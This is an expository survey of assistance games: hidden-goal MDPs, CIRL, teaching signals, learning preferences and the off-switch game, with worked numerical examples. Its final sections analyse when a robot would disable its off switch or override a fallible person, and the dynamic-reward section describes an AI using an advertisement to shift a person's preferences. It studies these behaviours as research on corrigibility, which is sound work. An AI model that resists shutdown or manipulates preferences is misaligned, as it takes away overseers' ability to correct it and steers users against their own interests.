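Because this policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-agent problem. After the assistant acts, the person acts with known probabilities, so the assistant can treat the effects of both actions as a single step of the environment. The problem would be an ordinary MDP if the assistant knew the goal, but because it doesn't, the problem is a POMDP whose state is the pair $(s, g)$, of which the assistant sees only $s$. Replacing $g$ with the reward parameters $\theta$ gives the assistance POMDP, where the hidden quantity can be any reward function the designer allows for.

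Each of the person's moves is then an observation about the goal:

$$P(g \mid \text{history}, a) \propto \pi(a \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid \text{history}).$$

The assistant updates its estimate of the person's goal after every move, while it can still help. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from completed behavior, such as a finished taxi trip.

The assistant also needs an estimate of $\pi$. Fern and colleagues start with a guess based on noisily rational choice, count it as a set number of observed actions, and add the real actions as they come in. Suppose the guess counts as ten actions, split evenly between two equally short routes. If a player then takes the left-hand route all ten times, the assistant gives that route a probability of $(5 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 75\%$. Learning from real actions matters in practice because some players in the door game always took the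 same path to a goal, whatever the assistant did.

### What watching is worth

A smaller example shows how an assistant should choose between acting, asking and waiting. A person wants to go through either the left or the right door, and the two are equally likely. Their first step goes left with probability 0.9 if they want the left door and 0.2 if they want the right. Opening the correct door saves them 3 units of effort, and opening the wrong one adds 2. Asking adds 1 and reveals the goal.

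Opening a door at once is worth $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$, and asking first is worth $3 - 1 = 2$. Suppose the assistant can also watch one step for free before it opens a door. The person steps left 55% of the time. The goal is then the left door with probability $0.45/0.55 = 0.82$, and opening that door is worth 2.09. The other 45% of the time they step right, the goal is the right door with probability 0.89, and opening it is worth 2.44. On average, watching is worth

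$$0.55 \times 2.09 + 0.45 \times 2.44 = 2.25.$$

An assistant that watches will still open the wrong door 15% of the time. Each error earns 5 less reward than opening the right door, so the average loss is 0.75, which is less than the penalty for asking a question.

Watching the person is useful only if it can improve the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant is already 95% sure that the person wants the left door. If the person steps right, the assistant's confidence falls to 70%, but the left door is still the better one to open. The assistant has learned something but still opens the same door, so watching adds nothing to the 2.75 it could expect from opening the left door at once.

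If the two doors are equally likely but asking a question reduces the reward by only 0.7, the best plan combines watching and asking. After a step to the right, opening the right door is worth 2.44 and asking is worth 2.3, so the assistant should open it. A step to the left is weaker evidence, so opening a door is then worth only 2.09 and the assistant should ask. This plan is worth 2.37, more than always asking or only watching. The designer doesn't have to write a rule for when to ask, because it follows from the probabilities and rewards.

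### Offers that people can refuse

The two-door example is easy to work out by hand, but Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal MDPs in general are PSPACE-complete, like other POMDPs. Ordinary POMDPs become easier (NP-complete) when the environment is deterministic, but hidden-goal MDPs remain PSPACE-complete because the person's choices can still be random. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person acts at random and reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

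Real people usually reveal more, so Fern and colleagues defined a narrower class, helper-action MDPs. For every action the person might take, the assistant can offer help that makes it easier, such as opening the door in that direction. The person acts competently without help, accepts any offer that suits their goal, and can ignore the others without loss. Even these problems are PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but a simple rule does well on them. The assistant tracks which goals are still possible and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probability.

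Each refusal at least halves the probability of the goals left on the list. If the offer suited half of it or more, all of those goals drop out, because the person would have accepted. If it suited less than half, so does the action the person took instead, since the assistant picked the most widely suitable offer. After $n$ refusals the remaining goals have a total probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and the true goal is among them, so

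$$n \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(g)}.$$

With 226 equally likely goals, the person refuses at most seven offers, however long the task. No rule can do much better in general, because Fern and colleagues built a case in which every assistant averages at least half as many mistakes as the bound allows.

The guarantee depends on the person never taking an action that doesn't suit their goal. If they do so even once, the assistant permanently rules out the true goal. The guarantee also compares the assistant only with a better-informed assistant helping the same person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter standard for their repeated games, comparing the results with those of the best pair of policies the person and assistant could have followed together.

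### Two shortcuts and twelve players

Outside this narrower class, Fern and colleagues turned to approximations. One of them scores each action by

$$H(a) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{history})\, Q_g(a),$$

where $Q_g(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ if the goal is $g$ and the assistant knows it from then on. The formula therefore assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step. In the two-door example, it values waiting at 3, asking at 2 and opening a door at 0.5. Waiting is the right choice there, but the formula would give the same numbers if the person's first step revealed nothing. The assistant would never pay for a question, because it always expects to find out the answer for free.

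The other shortcut simulates what happens if the assistant acts once and the person then finishes alone. By this estimate, waiting is worth 0, asking is worth −1 and opening a door is worth 0.5, so the assistant opens one immediately. It acts too early because it ignores the help it could give later.

Twelve computer science students tried both shortcuts in the door game and in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. In the kitchen, the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but Fern and colleagues did not let it pour them into the bowl, because nobody could undo the pouring.

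| Task | Shortcut | Actions saved |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Assumes the goal will soon be known | 51% |
| Doors | Simulates the person finishing alone | 55% |
| Kitchen | Assumes the goal will soon be known | 54% |
| Kitchen | Simulates the person finishing alone | 64% |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of the players' actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not reach 100% because the player always had to open the first door. In the door game, opening a wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant never waits and the two shortcuts behave much alike. Fern and colleagues suggest that the small difference arose because only the simulating version kept using its updated model of the player. In the kitchen, as expected from the two-door numbers, that version started helping early, while the other held back until one recipe was much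 more likely than the rest.

The savings are measured against the fewest actions a perfect player would need without help, not against the same students playing alone. This baseline probably understates the benefit, since the students sometimes took roundabout paths, and even then the assistant saved about half the actions. The assistant could not ask questions in either game.

Planning further ahead helped only a little. In simulations based on the students' recorded play, a search three moves deep raised the savings in the door game from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. The deeper search made no significant difference in the kitchen. The simulated players followed exactly the policy that the planner assumed, so real players might have benefited less.

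The most practical test used records of 810 times someone opened or saved a file on a computer with 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders, and a simulated user either picked one or navigated by hand. This took an average of 2.6 clicks with the Windows default, 1.37 with an existing prediction program and 1.23 with the new assistant. The new assistant did better partly because it treated an ignored suggestion as evidence about the user's goal and then made new suggestions. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that purpose-built programs could handle all three tasks with fewer resources, but they wanted one method that would cover many tasks without a separate design for each.

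The method needs a list of possible goals, and Fern and colleagues did not see how an assistant could learn that list by watching. It also assumes that the person ignores the assistant. Someone who knows a machine is watching might exaggerate their first step to the left to make their goal obvious, which turns the problem into a game.

### Learning first, or helping while learning

Reward learning could also produce a helpful robot. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explains what the POMDP adds, and Shah also discussed the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has one module that works out what the person wants and another that then acts on the result. An assistive system has a single policy that does both, and it learns about $\theta$ only because this will help it do better later.

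Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose the crust takes 40 minutes, the filling and baking take another 50, and Alice will be home in 40 minutes. If the robot guesses now, the pie will be ready in 90 minutes but will have the wrong filling two times out of three. If it waits to ask Alice before starting, the filling will be right but the pie will take 130 minutes. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot should make it first, ask Alice when she gets home and then add the filling. The right pie is then ready in 90 minutes.

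A two-module system cannot form this plan. The acting module cannot ask questions and plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it gains nothing by stopping after the crust. Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem, because the acting module still treats its current belief as final each time it runs. If it runs while Alice is out, it picks the most likely filling and carries on.

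Combining learning and acting also affects which questions the robot asks. A module that only learns Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians invaded, because each answer would tell it something about $\theta$. An assistive robot predicts which situations it is likely to face, so it expects no benefit from the Martian question unless it learns that Martians are on their way. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm left out the question about the unreachable pear for a similar reason. The assistive robot can also put off a question until the answer matters.

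The robot can also learn from watching what the person does. While loading the dishwasher, it may see Alice collecting flour and butter, infer that she is about to bake, and fetch the mixing bowl. A robot using standard IRL would watch her make an entire pie and help only the next time. That delay is especially harmful in a setting like Fern's, where the person may have a new goal in every episode. Watching finished trips shows how often the player wants gold, but not whether they want it on the current trip.

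Assistance and reward learning coincide when the interaction has two separate phases. In the first, the person and the robot only communicate about the reward. In the second, the robot acts and receives no more information. The best assistive policy is then to learn as much as possible in the first phase and maximise expected reward under the resulting belief in the second, which is what reward learning does. Reward learning can therefore be a good choice when the person will be unavailable later, or when the robot can easily ask in advance about everything worth knowing.

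Part of the advantage comes from how Shah and colleagues define the two approaches. If an engineer lets a reward learner's acting module ask questions and plan around the answers, the result counts as assistance. An engineer could also program "make the crust, then ask" by hand. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of a common design where people settle on a reward and then hand it to an optimiser than as a claim that reward learning could never produce such behaviour.

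The argument is also about perfect agents. Shah says the paper asks whether the optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to achieve it. Solving the POMDP exactly is rarely practical, and approximations can lose the benefits that motivated the approach, as Fern's shortcuts do when they assign no value to the information a question would reveal.

More realistic models of people make planning even harder. If people are still finding out what they like, as in the work of Chan and colleagues, the robot also has to track what they have learned. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the hidden state includes the person's memory, and the assistant decides which past observation to remind them of. According to the paper, standard POMDP methods often struggle with such large sets of possible beliefs. Newer solvers such as *AssistanceZero* use neural networks to predict the person's goal and next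 action, then search ahead with those predictions.

### Questions that emerged in training

An assistant may also learn to seek information without calculating any beliefs explicitly. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together in small grid worlds that contained two kinds of object. Only one network, the principal, was given the kind to collect as input, but the other, the assistant, received the same reward. They could not send each other messages, and each episode lasted only ten steps. The assistant had a memory, so it could use what the principal did early in an episode to decide what to do later.

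When the principal lost points for moving, the assistant learned to infer the target from the principal's behaviour and then collected almost all the objects itself. In another experiment, each network could see only one square around itself. The assistant learned to travel beside the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, and only then began collecting objects. It followed the principal because knowing the target led to a higher score later, even though following earned no reward of its own.

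In a further experiment, the assistant learned to do something close to asking a question. In half the episodes the assistant could see the target, which discouraged the principal from making the effort to tell it. When the assistant didn't know whether to collect an object, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. On average the principal lost 0.1 points per episode and the assistant gained 0.5, so answering was worth the effort. The experiment had only eight possible tasks, and the networks were tested on the same eight they had trained on.

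Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with people. Ten participants who were new to the research each played 40 games of collecting lemons or plums, 20 with a trained assistant and 20 without. They scored significantly higher with the assistant, which had never trained with a human.

This transfer to people is encouraging but fragile. Pairs of networks sometimes developed habits, such as always taking the first step in the same direction, which differed between training runs. An assistant that relies on such a habit may misinterpret a partner who doesn't share it, and it can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that appeared during training. Shah explains on TalkRL that when a network plays against itself in a competitive game, training keeps exposing and penalising its weaknesses. In a cooperative game, two networks that already coordinate well get the maximum score, so training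 doesn't push them to work well with other partners. Training with people would help, but people can't play a million games, and they differ from one another and change as they learn.

Woodward's assistant also shows why Shah separates what a system does from how people train it. Once trained, it worked out each player's goal from their movements, without a reward function or demonstrations for the new task. During training, however, it learned from a score the researchers had written by hand, with another network standing in for the person. Shah regards assistance mainly as a description of how a deployed system should behave, since people are absent from most of a large model's training. In his view, developers could use ordinary human feedback, such as comparisons, to train a system that asks about the pie filling at the right moment. The raters would have to see enough of the interaction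 to prefer the robot that made the crust and waited over one that baked a cherry pie without asking.

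## Assistance as a game: paperclips or staples

Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment, so it leaves out anything the person does to make their goal obvious to the assistant. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the basic form of the assistance game.

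A CIRL game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. The game begins by drawing the first state and the reward parameters $\theta$ from a distribution both players know. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, the players see the state, act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Because the players share the reward, the person can gain by teaching the robot, even without a separate reward for teaching.

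### What two staples mean

In the researchers' example, a person needs office supplies and starts by making two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1 - \theta$. At first, the robot treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Since the robot moves last and will learn nothing more, its best choice is to maximise the reward for $\bar\theta$, its average estimate of $\theta$. The expected reward is $90\bar\theta$ for 90 paperclips, $90(1 - \bar\theta)$ for 90 staples and 50 for 50 of each. The robot therefore makes 50 of each only when $\bar\theta$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

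Suppose the person ignores the robot, as standard IRL assumes, and has $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$ and one of each is worth 1, so the person makes two staples. Everyone with $\theta$ below 0.5 does the same. A robot that sees two staples can infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so its average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

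A person who foresees these responses will compare the totals instead:

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total value | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both $92(1 - \theta)$ and $92\theta$, which means

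$$\frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92},$$

or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At $\theta = 0.49$, the person gives up 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The robot has no reason to change its responses once it expects this behaviour. Two staples now mean that $\theta$ is below 41/92, with an average of 0.22, so 90 staples is still the best response. One of each means that $\theta$ is near 0.5, so 50 of each is still best. The two policies are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot's algorithm assumes that it is watching one.

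Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total in this game only from 69 to 69.27, because the person changes their behaviour for just 11% of those values. But even a robot that could see $\theta$ would raise the total only to 69.28, so the three signals convey nearly everything the robot can use.

### One planner for two players

Cooperative games with hidden information are usually much harder to solve than this one. If each player sees things that the other does not, each has to track what the other might believe, including what the other believes about them. Such games, called decentralised POMDPs, are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for solving them take doubly exponential time.

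A CIRL game avoids this problem because the only private information is $\theta$, which the person learns at the start. The person has seen everything the robot has seen, so they can work out the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single planner, which sees only what both players see. At each step, the planner chooses an action for the robot and a rule that specifies the person's action for each possible $\theta$. For example, part of a rule might be "Make one of each if $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92." The person then applies the rule using the $\theta$ they know.

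The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $|S|$ and $|\Theta|$ are the numbers of world states and possible values of $\theta$. As in any POMDP, the planner needs nothing from the history except its belief, which is the same as the robot's belief $b$ about $\theta$ together with the visible state. Some optimal pair of policies therefore has the form

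$$a^R = \pi^R(s, b), \qquad a^H = \pi^H(s, b, \theta).$$

The number of rules is still a difficulty. In a kitchen game, a person and a robot can each prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing, on each turn, and only the person knows which recipe they are making. With these four actions each and two possible recipes, there are $4^2 = 16$ rules for the person and 4 actions for the robot, or 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there are more than four million.

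Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to list these rules. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of an action $a^R$ and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do. While evaluating a plan, the algorithm already has the value of every follow-up for every $\theta$. It can therefore work out what a person with a given $\theta$ would do, and discard the alternatives:

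$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

Here $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ is the value of following plan $\sigma$ from state $s$ if the reward parameters are $\theta$. The planner now chooses only among the robot's actions and still finds an optimal solution. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times less. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The update can also handle a noisily rational person if it replaces the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions.

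### Teaching along a route and in a kitchen

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measured the benefit of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and collects reward on its own. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest at a known place and fades with distance. An expert who cares only about their own score steers the robot straight to the best place and keeps it there, so the robot learns little beyond where that place is.

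The simulated teacher used a simple approximation. It worked out the feature totals $\phi_\theta$ that the robot should expect to see from someone with its $\theta$, and chose the route $\tau$ that maximised

$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the route's own feature totals and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clear. In one case with two good places, the teacher visited both.

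The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random for each version of the task. Hadfield-Menell gives the average loss compared with a robot that knew the true reward:

| Features | Loss after expert demonstration | Loss after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

The robot ran ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in every case, so the whole improvement came from what the teacher chose to show. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate $\beta$. With a very high $\beta$, many different rewards predicted the same route, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was right by driving.

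In the kitchen game, a person can sometimes tell the robot which meal they want by waiting. A sandwich takes two pieces of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. In Malik and colleagues' solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich waits. The players can prepare four items in two rounds and the sandwich needs only three, so waiting doesn't delay the meal as long as the robot infers from it that the person wants a sandwich. When there were more recipes, a standard IRL robot helping a person who acts as if alone failed to make the right meal up to half the time.

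Teaching also made up for mistakes. In tests with simulated people, three ingredients and four recipes, teams in which the person taught made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even when the person's choices were noisy. When the person did not teach, the rate was about 70% with perfect choices and 40% with noisy ones. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot with real people and found some signs that they teach a robot they are working with, but describe the evidence as very preliminary.

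Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell said that designing a current AI system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk from AI. The system would have to track its uncertainty about people's objectives, and current inference methods can't do this well enough for an AI advanced enough to be dangerous.

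### Agreeing on what a signal means

The paperclip game has a second equilibrium with the signals reversed. The person makes two paperclips to ask for staples, and the robot responds with 90 staples. Someone with $\theta = 0.1$ then gets 81.2, compared with 82.8 under the usual code, because the two items they make themselves are worth less to them. Neither player can gain by switching codes alone. But if the person uses the usual code and the robot uses the reversed one, the robot makes 90 paperclips and the total value is 10.8.

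Two staples look like a request for staples, but some signals have no natural meaning, as Hadfield-Menell shows with a game based on Lavaland. The person demonstrates in a world without lava, where two routes are equally good, and the robot later has to decide whether to enter a world with lava. If the person picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing their policy alone. If they agree that the left-hand route means lava is harmful and the right-hand route means it is good, the robot always decides correctly. The opposite convention would work equally well, so a robot that assumes the wrong one will enter the lava world exactly when lava is harmful.

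On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes this as a tension between how much a signal can convey and how robust it is. A person and robot who share a code can communicate any reward, but the harm has no limit if they read the code differently. A plain demonstration conveys less but is more robust, because it relies only on people being roughly able to do what they want, and their worst mistakes tend to be rarer than their trivial ones.

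Lazarski and Fisac (July 2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for signals that a robot can work out without prior agreement. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. They have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

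Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of $b = 0.2$, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape and ignored the robot would always do this. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, because they could place the two remaining blocks in either order. A standard IRL robot therefore gives the wide shape a probability of

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b} = \frac{1}{3},$$

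and puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been sure that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, and assuming that the person is more rational does not help.

The alternative takes four steps:

1. Work out what a person acting alone would do for each goal.
2. Work out how a slightly noisy robot that expected this would respond.
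3. Find the person's best action for each goal, given that robot.
4. Have the real robot interpret the person's action as a choice made in step 3.

The noise in step 2 matters because a robot that always took its best action would build the tall shape regardless, and the person would gain nothing by signalling. With some noise, a person who wants the tall shape does better by putting a block on top, and one who wants the wide shape does better by putting it at the side, so the real robot knows the goal after one move.

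Lazarski and Fisac prove that one pass through these steps gives an optimal equilibrium if every goal has actions of its own and signalling loses no reward. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. The paperclip game meets neither condition, since three actions cannot distinguish every $\theta$ and signalling at $\theta = 0.49$ loses 0.02 of reward.

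This robot depends more heavily on being taught. If 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot assumes, it builds the wrong one this often:

| Robot expects | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| A person acting alone | 20% | 20% |
| A person who teaches | 0% | 40% |

The 40% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers have criticised such robots for being sensitive to whether people mean to teach. They reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result even if its model of them is inaccurate. The reply is persuasive for someone who knows how the robot interprets a block and wants to steer it. A newcomer who doesn't know this would be better off with the standard robot in this example, although that robot never builds the wide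 shape.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an assistant who interact repeatedly might learn a shared code from experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also in July 2026, analyse a game with $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees that round's preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant learns how much reward its response earned, but not how much another response would have earned.

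With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible policy pairs. The researchers make the search manageable by describing the assistant's policy as a list that gives one response for each action the person can take. The person then uses whichever action on the list gets the best result for their current preference. Adding an action and its response to a longer list helps less, because the list already serves more of the preferences well. For problems with diminishing returns like this, efficient algorithms can guarantee $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

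The players also have to find good policies separately. In the researchers' method, the person repeatedly computes a good pair of policies for the preferences seen so far and plays their half of it, changing it rarely. The assistant learns a response to each of the person's actions by trial and error, and adapts whenever the person's policy changes. Over $T$ rounds, their total shortfall against the 63% benchmark grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. If they agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the person spell out a new policy for the assistant in a series of actions, it grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Halving the average shortfall per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds without the codebook and four times as many with it.

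If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is a worst-case limit, and a particular pair may do much better. A more serious restriction is that the guarantee holds only if the person follows the prescribed algorithm. Few people would recompute a joint policy before asking for help, so the theorem describes what a well-coordinated pair can achieve more than what an ordinary user should expect.

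### People who are still finding out what they like

CIRL assumes that the person knows $\theta$ from the beginning. Chan and colleagues dropped this assumption in the assistive multi-armed bandit, which is named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the person asks for one of several options. The robot sees the request and provides that option or a different one. The person then finds out how much they like it, but the robot never sees this.

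If people know what they like and ask for it more often than anything else, the robot can provide whatever they have requested most. On average, it will make only a finite number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a person knows that black tea is always worth 0.5 to them, but doesn't know that green tea is worth 1 on 80% of occasions and 0 on the rest. If their first green tea is a bad one, they ask for black tea from then on, and the robot serves black tea forever.

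A robot that takes into account that the person is still learning can occasionally serve green tea again. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can reduce the share of bad choices to zero in the long run, as long as the person asks for the option with the best results so far more often than any other. The robot has to keep offering every option, but less and less often.

They also found that a better learner is not always easier to help. Someone who asks for the same thing again after enjoying it, and switches at random after a disappointment, does poorly alone because they never settle on the best option. But the robot can infer from each request whether they liked the last thing they had, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

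In simulations, the researchers trained robots to help with four options over 50 rounds, where each choice earned 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward:

| How the person learns | Robot trained for this kind of learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
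| Chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a published model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences did worse than no help for four of the five learners. The robot trained for the near-optimal learner also did slightly worse than no help, because the training only approximates the best policy.

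These learners follow textbook strategies, and the study included no real people. A designer would have to find out how a particular person learns, which is harder than choosing a $\beta$, and a wrong guess can do harm. The robot trained for the near-optimal learner reduced the reward of nearly every other kind of learner. The robot trained for the first learner in the table was safer, since it helped every kind except the near-optimal one.

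### Preferences that change

The $\theta$ in a CIRL game also stays the same throughout. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell discusses two ways to understand $\theta$. If it is what someone feels like today, we can reasonably assume that they know it and act on it, but it will change. If it is what would be good for them overall, it may well be constant, but they may not know it, and its connection to their behaviour could be extremely complicated.

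Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round, but assume that chance or circumstance fixes the whole sequence before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds. But a real assistant can easily affect what people want by choosing what they see and try.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP to cover this. In its Dynamic Reward MDPs, $\theta$ can change over time and the AI's actions can influence it, so a person may value the same event differently before and after the change. Suppose the person in the office starts with $\theta = 0.5$, and the robot can show them an advertisement that raises it to 1. If the robot advertises and then makes 90 paperclips, they are worth 90 by the person's new preferences and 45 by their old ones. Making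 50 paperclips and 50 staples without the advertisement is worth 50.

A robot that counts the preferences people end up with will therefore advertise. A robot that counts their original preferences will not, but it will keep serving those preferences after someone has changed their mind for good reasons. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such settings and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. It also finds that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence.

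### Several people

CIRL also includes only one person, who shares the robot's reward and so never gains by misleading it. When a robot serves people with different aims, one of them can gain by misleading it. Suppose it makes supplies for Ana, with $\theta = 0.8$, and Ben, with $\theta = 0.4$, and maximises the sum of their rewards. Ninety paperclips are worth 72 to Ana and 36 to Ben, a total of 108, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth a total of 100. If Ben acts as if his $\theta$ were 0.2, the robot calculates a total of only 90 for the paperclips and makes 50 of each instead. Ben's reward rises from 36 to 50, and Ana's falls from 72 to 50.

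Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their model to such groups by borrowing from mechanism design, the branch of economics in which economists look for rules under which people do best by being honest. One such rule would charge Ben the 22 points that Ana loses because he exaggerates, which is more than he gains. To apply it, the robot would need to know that a point is worth as much to Ana as to Ben, and it cannot learn that from their choices alone.

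## The off-switch game: does uncertainty make an agent accept correction?

An owner can switch off a household robot that has misunderstood what they want, but only if the robot leaves the switch working. Many objectives give the robot a reason to disable it. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot in an assistance game, which shares the person's reward but doesn't know what it is, would be corrigible of its own accord.

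Their game has one round. The robot has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$ and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, for example by disabling its switch, which earns $U$
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +4 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once gives an average of −1. A rational person would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting gives an average of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, and the robot waits.

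### Why waiting is never worse

The theorem covers any belief the robot might have. A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0, so waiting always earns the larger of $U$ and 0. Neither of the other choices can beat that in any single case, so neither can beat it on average:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0).$$

The robot strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be good and could be bad. Its advantage over the next best choice is

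$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\big\}.$$

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting. In the example they are 2 and 3, so $\Delta = 2$.

The person's decision is useful to the robot because it reveals whether $U$ is positive. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would have an expected value of −0.5 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent accept shutdown by adjusting its reward, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to leave the decision to the person.

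### Confident robots and careless people

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting earns

$$0.5 \times 4(1 - e) - 0.5 \times 6e = 2 - 5e,$$

so the robot defers as long as $e$ is below 0.4. Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +4. Acting earns 3.5 and waiting earns $3.8 - 4.1e$, so it defers only if $e$ is below about 0.07. At 99% the limit is about 0.015, and a robot that is certain will wait only for someone who never errs.

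Sometimes a robot should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But the robot applies the same reasoning to adults, and its confidence may be misplaced.

In their own model of mistakes, the person is noisily rational and errs less when more is at stake. With $\beta = 0.5$, this person would let the −6 action through 5% of the time and block the +4 action 12% of the time. The robot that is 95% sure then expects 3.33 from waiting and 3.5 from acting, so it bypasses the person, almost entirely because they might block the good action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though the 95% case shows that some uncertainty may not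 be enough.

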